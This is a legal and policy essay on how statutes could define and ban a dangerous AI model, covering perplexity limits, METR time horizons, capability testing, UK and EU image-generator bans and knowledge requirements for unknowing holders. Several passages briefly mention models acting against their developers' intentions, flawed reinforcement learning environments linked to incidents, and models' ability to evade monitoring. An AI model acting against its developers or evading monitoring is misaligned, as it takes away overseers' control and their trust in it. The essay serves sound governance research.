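Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that the loss is an excellent research tool but makes a poor limit, for three reasons. One is that it measures only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives two examples that compare OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it would have reached a limit first, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

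OpenAI's data supports Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much capability rises when perplexity stays the same. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. If the pattern also holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a perplexity limit would have cut the rate of progress by about half at most. At 6.9 points a year, a company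 could stay at the limit and still gain nearly 14 points in two years.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no effort. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to find subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick.

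Even scores that nobody has manipulated can be hard to compare, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 600 on a 1,000-character passage. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 2.4 and its perplexity is about 11. If the other splits it into 200 tokens, its loss per token is 3 and its perplexity is about 20. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.6 for both. Ivanov corrected for tokenization, and a law would have to require the same correction.

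The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

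Larsen and colleagues agree that perplexity is an incomplete measure but would still welcome a limit on it, with an independent party judging compliance. They expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the rules. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Somebody could then steal those methods, or a company could abandon the limit and catch up quickly.

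These are reasonable arguments for a temporary agreement among a few large companies, but perplexity would work badly as a definition of M. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't measure its loss from before reinforcement learning, because that training changed the weights. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it is a weak measure of the laboratory skill.

### Time horizons

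METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simple version is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1, the model would complete 89% of one-hour tasks, half of 8-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks.

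A statute could prohibit models with a horizon above 8 hours on specified tasks. Legislators would understand this more easily than an index score of 154, and the scale has no maximum. However, measuring longer horizons requires harder tasks. A passage reproduced by 53AI, a Chinese website, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR has since added harder tasks, and in November 2026 it reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

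New tasks are expensive because skilled people have to do them first. If three people each attempt a hundred 16-hour tasks at $100 an hour, their pay alone comes to $480,000. The regulator would pay this once per set of tasks, not per model, so a government could afford it. A more basic problem is that METR's tasks are mostly about software. A model with a long horizon in programming might be useless in a laboratory, and the ability to give short but decisive laboratory advice would hardly affect a model's measured horizon. The measure would suit a ban on models that can do long projects without supervision better than a ban on M.

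### The weights or the whole system

The same model file can pass or fail a capability test depending on how many attempts the test allows and what tools the model can use. Suppose a model solves a certain design problem in 5% of attempts. A user who can recognise a correct answer and tries 50 times will get at least one 92% of the time. The model would therefore score 5% if the test allows one attempt, but 92% if it allows 50 and a way of checking them. Search engines, laboratory software and programs that break a job into steps can also raise the score.

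A ban on systems would make it illegal to run M with the tools that raise its capability above the legal limit. M's file alone would remain legal, so one person could publish the file, another could publish the tools, and any buyer could connect them in minutes. The ban could still work against companies that sell access to a complete product.

If the ban instead covers the weights, the law has to say which tools count. A law that counted no tools would miss what users can easily do, but one that counted every existing tool could make an old file illegal when someone released a better tool, even if the file's holder had done nothing. The Commission strongly advises providers who contest their classification to describe the expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can take in at once). That is a sensible starting point, but people who download an open model may use tools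 its developer never expected.

The more workable choice is to test the weights with a standard set of tools, a fixed number of attempts and a fixed budget for extra training, all specified in P. The regulator could update P as tools improve and announce each change in advance. An unchanged file could still become illegal, but its holder would know the deadline for deleting it.

### Who does the testing

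The computation is cheap. If M writes 100,000 tokens on each of the 200 tasks, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $110 at the chip prices used for the earlier estimates. The same test on E, which is much smaller, costs less than 50 cents. Giving M fifty attempts per task would raise the cost to about $5,600.

Testing whether a model makes real harm easier costs far more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a threat simulation for biological weapons. Novices attempt simulated versions of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and the examiner compares the two groups' success rates.

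Suppose 18 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it. The difference is 16 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 33, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference. Paying 100 people $200 a day for two working weeks costs $200,000, before any laboratory space or supervision. A regulator could run such a trial for M and a few suspected equivalents, but not for thousands of fine-tunes. For those it would need a cheaper written test, and evidence that scores on it predict the trial's results.

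The EU puts much of the testing on providers, who have the training records, staff and computers to do it. A regulator can't simply trust the results, especially under a ban, when a bad result would make the company's product illegal. Outside reviewers also depend on companies for information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the review.

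Someone who downloads G has none of this. They could run the sample tasks and perhaps learn that G was far below or far above the line. If it scored 54%, they would know no more about G than the examiner did about D. To do better, they would need the secret tasks and the skill to bring out hidden abilities. Trying to get a model to give instructions for dangerous laboratory work might also itself be a crime.

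In practice, an ordinary holder could learn that G was illegal only from a published finding. The regulator could test G and list its hash, and possessing it could become an offence some weeks later. Someone with the original file could check it against the list, but the hash of a quantized copy would not be there.

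## Banning by purpose: image generators

In 2026 the UK and the EU both passed laws that ban AI image generators largely according to what somebody made, changed or sold them for. A prosecutor who can prove that purpose doesn't have to show which model the generator descends from, how much compute its training took or how it scores on a test.

### The UK offence

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, creates an offence covering generators of child sexual abuse images. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, offenders take an ordinary image model and fine-tune it on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some then sell the fine-tuned model. Making or possessing the images was already illegal, but possessing the model was not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such images, found a web page linking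 to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

Under section 72, a person commits an offence by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence covers both a file of weights and a model that people use through a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

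Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own versions of the offence. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, CSA images include some drawings and cartoons, but the Scottish definition includes only photographs and images that look like photographs. The Scottish offence would therefore not cover a model made only to draw such cartoons.

The defendant has to prove any defence. One covers people who did not know what they had and had no cause to suspect it, and another covers those who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Others cover work to prevent or investigate crime, the intelligence agencies, and the communications regulator Ofcom. A hosting company commits no offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know the file was a generator and removed it promptly once it found out.

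The offence still had no start date in late August 2026. Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a course for lawyers, notes that many of the act's offences need further regulations to come into force.

### What "made or adapted" covers

The phrase "made or adapted" comes from weapons law. Under the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, an offensive weapon is an article made or adapted for use for causing injury, or one that its carrier intends to use that way. A knuckleduster is made for injury, a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it, and a kitchen knife counts only if the carrier means to hurt someone. The CSA offence covers only the first two categories. Someone who downloads an ordinary image model and plans to make abuse images with it therefore does not possess a CSA image generator, although making the images is a crime.

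"Adapted" covers a fine-tune of any base model, so a regulator doesn't have to list the hundreds of general image models that an offender could start from, or update the list when a new one comes out. "Made" covers a model trained from random weights for the same use, which a descent rule would miss. "Facilitating" probably covers an adapter, even though the adapter is useless without a base model. It might also cover a collection of training images or a script prepared for making such a generator.

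English courts have read "adapted" to require a change to the thing itself. In *R v Formosa* (1990), the Court of Appeal held that a washing-up liquid bottle filled with acid was not a weapon "adapted" for discharging a noxious liquid, because nobody had altered the bottle. That case was about firearms law, but a court that followed it would hold that typing a prompt into a general model doesn't adapt the model.

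Quantization alters a model. Suppose an offender quantizes a general image model to make abuse images on a laptop, and a hobbyist uses the same program and settings on the same model to draw landscapes. The two resulting files are identical, but on a literal reading the first is a CSA image generator and the second is not. A court could avoid this result by counting only changes that make the model better at the forbidden task. That would fit the factsheet, which describes the targets as people who "optimise" models, but the word does not appear in the act.

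Suppose M is an image model that its developer made to produce abuse images. A and B are clearly illegal because they differ from M only in format. F is illegal if its maker ran M's recipe to get another such generator, and E and G are illegal if their makers had the same aim. None of these judgments requires comparing a model with M.

D is a harder case because hobbyists often merge image models to combine their styles, and D's maker may have wanted only M's realistic skin and lighting. D might still be able to produce abuse images, but nobody would have made it for that purpose. D's maker committed an offence by possessing M, but anyone who later downloads D could argue that D is legal. The prosecution could reply that one-fifth of D comes from M, which was made for the forbidden use. The act doesn't settle whether M's purpose carries over to a merged model. It is equally unclear about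 C if C's maker fine-tuned M to stop it producing abuse images, because M was made for the forbidden use and C was adapted for a lawful one.

The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse. The act has no separate exemption for developers, so this depends on courts reading "for use for" to mean a use the maker intended, not one the maker merely foresaw. Parliament used clearer words for another of the act's offences, which, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), covers adapting equipment "with the intention" of using it to take covert intimate recordings.

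### Permission to test

An examiner may have to generate abuse images to find out whether a model can produce them. The House of Lords heard in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution for this (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) gives the government's reason for a remedy, which is that without such tests developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

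Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, let the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers. The defence can cover investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology for prohibited material, and testing whether people could use it to create such material. The second activity matters for general models, which nobody made for that purpose. The sections don't protect anyone until the Secretary of State makes regulations and authorises the testers.

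A purpose ban needs this defence even more than a capability ban does. An examiner might fine-tune a model to see whether a hidden ability comes back, and a prosecutor could say that the examiner adapted it for the forbidden use.

### Nudification tools

Section 99 of the same act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, creates a second, broader offence for tools that make fake intimate images of people, often called nudification tools. The offence has been in force since 29 June and carries a maximum sentence of three years. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on it.

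This offence covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing for use as a generator of such images, but not possessing one. The prosecution must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied it for that use. A company that advertises an app for undressing people in photographs therefore can't avoid liability by claiming that it intended the app for artists. Because the supplier's purpose is enough, someone who sells an unaltered general model as a nudifier can be guilty even though its developer is not. The CSA offence, by contrast, requires that somebody made or adapted the thing for the forbidden use. A defendant who took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the pictured person's consent has a defence.

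The EU has gone further towards covering general models. It amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the new bans took effect on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the main ban, which prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

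Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system falls under the bans if somebody designed it to produce the forbidden output, or if that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because the system lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. The second test doesn't depend on purpose. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that companies and other organisations that merely use a system break the ban only if they use it specifically to create such material.

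The EU bans do little about private copies. The AI Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and it exempts research before a system goes on the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bans apply to systems, so a file of weights alone may fall outside them. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights group EDRi, criticises lawmakers for rushing the bans and still letting companies export systems that are illegal in the EU. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

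The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones, but does not ban the tools used to make the fakes. Minnesota does ban such tools, and its bill, as introduced in 2025, barred anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" images of identifiable people with it. That wording does not depend on the tool's purpose, so it could cover a general image generator as easily as a dedicated app.

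Masnick and Moody argue in *nudification*, a collection of Techdirt posts, that Minnesota's law is too broad to satisfy the First Amendment. The law defines "intimate parts" to include the inner thigh, and it applies even if the person pictured consented. Elon Musk sued over the law after people used his Grok chatbot to undress others in photographs. In September 2026 a judge ruled against him, reasoning that someone who waits almost three months to sue can't claim irreparable harm. That reasoning apparently leaves the constitutional question open.

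| Law | Acts covered | General model that users misuse | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, CSA image generators | making, adapting, possessing, supplying | not covered | passed, but no start date by late August 2026 |
| UK, fake intimate images | making, adapting, supplying | covered if made or supplied for that use, judged by a reasonable person | in force since June 2026 |
| EU | marketing, putting into service, using | covered if it lacks reasonable safeguards | in force since December 2026 |
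| Minnesota | letting users nudify images (bill as introduced) | covered | challenge failed at first in September 2026 |

### Mixed purposes and proof

A developer can have more than one purpose. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model for adult pornography, knows that some customers want abuse images, and tunes it for them too. The UK's CSA offence doesn't require the forbidden use to be the only or main purpose, so a court could convict on the second purpose. That seems right here, because hardly anyone outside law enforcement and testing has a lawful use for the forbidden ability. But if the same rule applied to an ability with many lawful uses, it would make a legitimate product illegal because its developer had a minor forbidden purpose.

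American copyright law deals with mixed purposes in more detail. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans a tool that breaks copy protection if its maker designed it primarily for that purpose, if it has little other commercially significant use, or if its seller markets it for that purpose. The second condition lets a court consider a tool's other uses when its maker's aims are unclear. But a word such as "primarily" also makes the ban easier to avoid for a maker who can add enough lawful features.

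Advertising is often the best evidence of purpose, and a law can rely on it without being vague. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court upheld a local rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The court thought a shopkeeper could understand both terms, since "designed" refers to the features the manufacturer gave an item and "marketed" refers to how the shop sells it. Someone selling a model likewise knows how they advertise it, although a person who receives the file later may never have seen the advertisement.

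Training data can also be strong evidence of purpose, depending on how much of it is abuse images. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to over 5 billion images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. That is about one image in 5 million, which shows careless collection rather than intent. A fine-tuning set made up mostly of abuse images would leave little doubt about the maker's purpose, though investigators would usually have to find it on the maker's computer.

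### Models with lawful purposes

Purpose works as a test for CSA image generators because the people who cause the harm are mostly the ones who set out to build or obtain them. But the developer of M, the language model that gives expert help with dangerous laboratory work, wanted a general assistant, and the dangerous skill came from training on a great deal of science. A ban on models "made or adapted for use for" such work would miss M, its copies, and any G whose developer also wanted an assistant. It would cover C if somebody had made C by fine-tuning M to improve the dangerous skill. That would be a useful offence, and it would apply whichever model the person started from.

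If the legislature is mainly worried about a highly autonomous model that acts against its makers' wishes, the makers' purpose is almost no help in deciding which models to ban, because every developer could truthfully deny wanting that outcome. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this problem by presuming a forbidden aim whenever somebody exceeds its compute limits.

A drafter could instead ban any model designed to carry out long projects without supervision. This purpose would often be easy to prove, since companies advertise the ability. But the ban would also cover a start-up that aimed for such a model and produced a weak one, and it would miss a highly autonomous model whose developer had wanted a coding assistant. Companies could respond by changing their advertisements. The law would also have to define "long" with a number, such as a time horizon of 8 hours, which would require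 measuring what the model can do.

The EU's rule on missing safeguards is easier to extend to general models. A law could prohibit supplying any model that foreseeably and reproducibly gives dangerous laboratory help because it lacks effective safeguards. M's developer could comply by offering M as a service and screening requests. Publishing the weights would be much harder to justify, because anyone who downloads them can skip the screening and remove the refusals by fine-tuning. If courts decided that safeguards users can bypass this way were not effective, the law would in practice ban the release of M's weights, even though M's developer intended only lawful uses.

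## People who hold a prohibited model without knowing it

Once somebody has published M's weights, most people with a copy will have had no part in making M, and some won't know they have it. How much they could find out depends on the statute's test and on how they got the model.

Each of these six holders could have a prohibited model without knowing it. One person downloaded M while it was legal. A company runs a customer-service application that a supplier built on C. A hobbyist downloaded D because it writes good dialogue. A hosting site stores models for its users. A university researcher collects open models to study them. A developer trained a new model on web text, some of which M had written.

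Anyone who has the files can compute their hashes and look them up, or compare the configuration file with a design described in the statute. The company can do neither if its supplier runs C on the supplier's own servers. For the other tests, holders need facts that they must get from somebody else or work out by testing:

| Holder | Lineage | Training compute | Capability | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
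| Early downloader of M | knows it is M | known if the developer published it | public reports about M | developer's advertising |
| Company using C | what the supplier discloses | what the supplier discloses | little, because customers don't ask about laboratory work | supplier's advertising |
| Hobbyist with D | the merged models, if D's page names them | almost nothing | sample tasks, but D is borderline | D's download page |
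| Hosting site | uploader's description | uploader's description | could test, at a cost | uploader's description |
| Researcher | could compare weights, if allowed a copy of M | published figures | can test thoroughly | published descriptions |
| Developer | knows the data sources, but not which web pages M wrote | knows | can test the new model | knows |

The hosting site could learn more about its models than it usually does by running the 200-task laboratory test on them. At the chip prices used earlier, testing 2 million models of E's size would cost a little under $1 million. A large site could afford that, but the regulator would have to trust it with the secret tasks.

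A researcher who tests a model and finds a dangerous skill becomes a knowing holder as soon as the result comes in, while someone who never tests the model can honestly claim not to know what it can do. Without some protection for researchers, the law would discourage the people best able to identify prohibited models from testing them.

### What a holder has to know

American criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. For a possession offence, this normally means the holder knew the facts that made the possession illegal, even if they didn't know the law.

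The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to a modified gun in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Officers searching Staples's home found an AR-15, which normally fires one shot per trigger pull. Somebody had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from the military M-16, and in tests the rifle fired automatically. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically for him and that he hadn't known it could. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough for Staples to know he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated, and the jury convicted him.

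The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the government should have had to prove that Staples knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun. The statute didn't mention knowledge, but the court would not infer from this that Congress wanted to imprison people who had, for example, inherited a rifle and left it untouched in an attic. About half of American homes contained a gun, so owning one did not alert people that they might be breaking the law. The court distinguished *United States v. Freed* (1971), in which the defendant knew he had hand grenades. The government did not have to prove he also knew they were unregistered, because nobody would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades is not innocent.

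Models are closer to rifles than to grenades, since millions of people lawfully download them. A court that followed *Staples* would probably require proof that the holder knew the fact that made the model prohibited. Under a descent rule, that fact is that the weights came from M. The hobbyist would be innocent if D's page didn't mention M, even though an examiner could prove the connection by comparing weights. The early downloader is more like the man with the grenades, because not having heard of the ban is no defense for someone who knows the file is M.

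Under a capability test, the holder would have to know that the model gives expert help with dangerous laboratory work, but probably not its exact score. Someone who has used the model for that work knows this, just as the owner of an automatic rifle learns that it is automatic by firing it, but someone who has only used the model for translation does not. Under a compute test, almost no one who downloaded a model would know that its training compute was over the limit unless the developer had published the figure, so a ban on possessing any model above 10²⁶ FLOP would rarely lead to a conviction.

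*Staples* left some uncertainty even for guns. In a Justice Department memorandum to federal prosecutors, Keeney (1996), *Department Memorandum*, reported that appeals courts disagreed about whether the knowledge requirement applied to every weapon covered by the act. A drafter could avoid this disagreement by specifying which facts the holder must know.

Adding the word "knowingly" may not be enough, because it can be unclear what the person must know. In *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1994), the Supreme Court interpreted a federal law against knowingly shipping or receiving sexually explicit images of minors. Grammatically, "knowingly" seemed to apply only to the shipping or receiving, but the Court held that the defendant must also know that the material was sexually explicit and that a performer was a minor. Otherwise the law would cover a shop that returned developed film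 without looking at it, a courier who delivered a sealed box, and a new tenant who stored the previous tenant's unopened mail.

The hosting site is in much the same position as the courier, because it knows that it distributes a file called "storywriter-v3" but not that the file contains M's weights. A ban on "knowingly distributing a derivative of M" should therefore require knowledge of the connection to M. The court also noted that Congress had treated producers more strictly, because they meet the performers and can check their ages. Producers bore the risk of a mistake and had to keep records. Similarly, the makers of C and D chose which weights to start from, so it is reasonable to expect more from them than from the people who download the result. However, D's maker could also be innocent if somebody had hidden M inside one of the merged models.

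*McFadden v. United States* (2015) deals with substances that are illegal because they resemble listed drugs. McFadden sold a video store "bath salts", white powders with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine. He said he hadn't known the law treated them as controlled substances. The Supreme Court held that the government could prove the necessary knowledge in two ways. It could show that the seller knew the powder was controlled under the federal drug laws, even without knowing what it was. Or it could show that the seller knew which substance it was, including the features that made it illegal, even without knowing its legal status.

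For models, the first way would cover someone who buys an unnamed file from a seller of banned models, knowing that it is prohibited but not whether it is M, C or something else. The second would cover someone who knows that a model descends from M but has never read the statute. The second would not cover the company using C if the company knew only that its application contained some kind of language model.

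The court rejected the government's broader argument that knowing the powder was illegal or regulated under some law would be enough. So a holder's belief that a model only breached its licence shouldn't prove that they knew it was banned.

Under *McFadden*, prosecutors can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence, such as evidence that a defendant hid their activities or avoided the police. Some of McFadden's packets had labels denying that they contained certain listed drugs or their analogues. Similarly, if a seller writes "contains no M weights" on a download page without any way of knowing that, the denial may suggest that the seller suspected a connection to M. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, so a company can't protect itself by telling its supplier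 never to reveal which model the supplier uses.

These protections are also weaker for someone who uses a prohibited model in another crime. The D.C. Circuit (2012) considered a law that lengthened the sentence for using a gun in certain crimes if the gun was a machine gun. The court held that the government did not have to prove the defendant knew the gun could fire automatically, because the defendant was already guilty of deliberate wrongdoing. A legislature could likewise add prison time for using M in a fraud without requiring proof that the fraudster knew which model it was.

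### Conviction and seizure without fault

English courts have been much stricter about some weapons. In *Regina v Deyemi and Another* (2007), the defendants had an electrical stun device that they said they had mistaken for a torch. The Court of Appeal held that Parliament had intended a "draconian prohibition" to control dangerous weapons. According to a summary by LCCSA (2007), an association of London criminal lawyers, the prosecution had to prove that the defendants possessed the object and that it was a prohibited weapon, but not that they knew or could have known what it was.

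Under that rule, the hobbyist would be guilty even if D's maker had carefully hidden M's contribution. Strict liability is meant to make people check before they acquire something dangerous. But the hobbyist can't check whether D was derived from M without a copy of M, and it would be illegal to have one. Parliament's offence for child abuse image generators is less strict, because it allows defendants to prove that they didn't know what they had.

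The government can also take property without convicting anyone. In civil forfeiture, it sues the property rather than the owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Asset Forfeiture* explains that this is why cases can have names like *United States v. $52,000.00, More or Less*. *Innocent Owner Protections*, by the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against forfeiture, describes *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996). Detroit police had seized a family car after finding Tina Bennis's husband in it with a prostitute, and the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require a defence for a blameless owner. Congress created one for federal cases in 2000.

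That defence would not let an innocent holder keep M, because it does not cover contraband, meaning property that is illegal to possess. Contraband also has fewer procedural protections. Under the U.S. Code's forfeiture rules (2022), an agency that fails to notify an owner of a seizure in time must return the property unless it is contraband.

Losing the file harms an innocent holder far less than a prison sentence would. The government could limit the harm further by ordering the holder to delete the model instead of seizing a disk that also contains years of unrelated work. The company using C could still lose a great deal, because its application may stop working until it finds a replacement.

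### Files that become illegal without changing

The US Constitution forbids punishing someone for an act that was legal when they did it. This would protect the early downloader from punishment for downloading M, but probably not for keeping it after the ban. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed Georgia to seize alcohol that its owner had bought lawfully before the state banned possession. The ban was not retroactive because it applied to the owner's continued possession.

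Capability tests make it harder to give fair warning, because a new tool or method can raise an unchanged file's score above the legal limit. Suppose the limit is 50% and G scores 40% when its holder downloads it, but a prompting method published two years later raises its score to 60%.

*Staples* considered similar cases, including a rifle whose parts can wear down until it fires automatically and a car whose emissions can rise above the legal limit between inspections. The court would not assume that Congress meant to imprison owners who hadn't noticed such changes. G's holder has an even better excuse, because inspecting the file would show no change.

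*Lambert v. California* (1957) also supports the holder. Los Angeles required people with felony convictions to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a resident who did not know about this rule, because she had done nothing that would have alerted her to it. Someone who merely leaves G on a disk has likewise done nothing that would alert them to a ban. G should therefore become illegal only some time after the regulator publishes its finding, not on the day somebody discovers the prompting method.

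### Protecting holders

The American ban on bump stocks, attachments that help a semi-automatic rifle fire rapidly, shows how a transition period can work. In December 2018 the government reinterpreted an old statute to class bump stocks as machine guns, although it had previously told owners that many of them were legal. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without compensation. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024 because bump stocks did not fit the statute's definition of a machine gun.

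A surrender period would have to require people to delete their copies, because someone who hands in one copy of M can keep another. The period would also give people time to download M before the deadline. A legislature could reduce that risk by banning distribution immediately and possession 90 days later, but people who already had M could still make extra copies during those 90 days.

A permanent exemption for copies obtained before a cut-off date would be harder to enforce. Federal law lets Americans keep machine guns registered before May 1986, and each gun has a serial number. But two copies of M are identical, and anyone can edit a file's date. A holder with one exempt copy could make a hundred more and claim that they all predated the cut-off. Cut-off dates work better for training, because a long run leaves logs and payment records that show when it started.

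A law could also require deletion only after the holder receives a notice. A hosting site can send one to every account that downloaded a file, and anyone who keeps the model after reading it can no longer claim ignorance. Developers whose training data included M's outputs would need a notice about their own finished models, because a general warning that M's text is on the web would not help them. The main drawback is that notices don't reach people who downloaded the model anonymously or got it from a friend.

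A safe harbour would protect people who check a file against the published list when they download it and then, say, every 90 days. Checking M takes a little over an hour, so the burden is modest. But changing one bit gives a banned file a new hash, so the next holder could check it honestly and find no match. The protection should end if the holder learns in some other way where the file came from. A hosting site could run the checks for its users, but it would have to tell them if a model they had downloaded was later banned.

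When a hash lookup isn't enough, a holder could ask the regulator for an advance ruling. American courts already protect people who reasonably rely on an official's assurance that their conduct is legal. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a protester whom the police had told where to demonstrate. Applicants would need immunity while they waited for a ruling, since asking about a model means admitting to having it. Ruling on every new Qwen derivative would take about 70,000 decisions a year at the 2026 rate, so the regulator would probably have to limit rulings to companies and widely used models.

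Researchers need a licence that covers both possessing and testing prohibited models. Two Supreme Court cases suggest how courts might treat honest mistakes about such a licence. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the court held that the government had to prove that a man knew he had the immigration status that made his possession of a gun illegal. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), it held that the knowledge requirement in a drug law also applied to the law's exception for authorised prescriptions. By the same reasoning, a researcher who honestly believed that the university's licence covered C should not be guilty of knowingly possessing it without authorisation. But every licensed laboratory is another place from which somebody could steal M, and strict security rules would exclude many independent researchers.

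Compensation is hard to design because copying a model costs almost nothing. If the government paid $100 for each deleted copy, people would make copies to delete them. It makes more sense to pay part of the cost of replacing a prohibited model for businesses that can show they were using it before the ban. This could be expensive, and it would reward companies that hadn't asked their suppliers where a model came from. *Samuels* suggests that the Constitution might not require any payment.

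### How the draft treaty treats existing models

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids most of these problems by not restricting possession of existing models. Developers have openly released the weights of many of the 50 to 100 models that were already above the treaty's training limit in mid-2025, so Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them. The draft limits only further training of these models.

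They also thought this was safe enough, because they judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of substantially speeding up the development of superintelligence. But they warn that if running a model can already cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as training. M might be such a model, so the draft's leniency towards existing models is a poor guide to how a legislature should treat M.

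The draft anticipates that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better. Its technical body would monitor such advances and could revise the limits on training, computing clusters and research. The draft has no procedure for making people delete an old model that becomes dangerous this way.

Chip owners get a transition period, because governments have 120 days to locate large clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Owners may keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could compensate owners if it took their chips. Remote use and compensation are easier to arrange for chips than for weights, because an owner who hands over a chip cannot keep a copy.

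The draft is much harsher on people who train models, because it assumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. C's fine-tuning was over the limit, so the assumption would apply to C's maker even if they only wanted a better translation tool.

This difference between holders and trainers is partly justified. A downloader may be unable to learn a model's history, but anyone planning a training run can count its operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody would exceed that limit by accident. The assumption also lets governments stop a run without first proving what a secretive developer wanted.

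A presumption of intent would not work in an American criminal trial, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume the intent that the prosecution has to prove. Congress could get the same practical result by making it a crime to knowingly exceed the compute limit without permission, whatever the developer's aim. That offense would also describe C's maker more fairly, as someone who broke a training limit.

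### Copies that survive

The main objection to protecting holders is that it could leave a banned model on thousands of disks. Suppose 100,000 people have M. Notices reach 80% of them, and 90% of those people delete it. That leaves 28,000 copies, any one of which could be used to put M back on the web.

Justice Antonin Scalia made a related argument in his dissent in *X-Citement Video*. The people who produce child pornography are often abroad or hard to find, and it is hard to prove that a dealer knew a performer's age. Scalia thought anyone who knowingly entered the pornography trade could fairly be required to make sure it did not involve children. A supporter of strict liability for models could similarly argue that people who download powerful models should accept the risk that one of them is banned.

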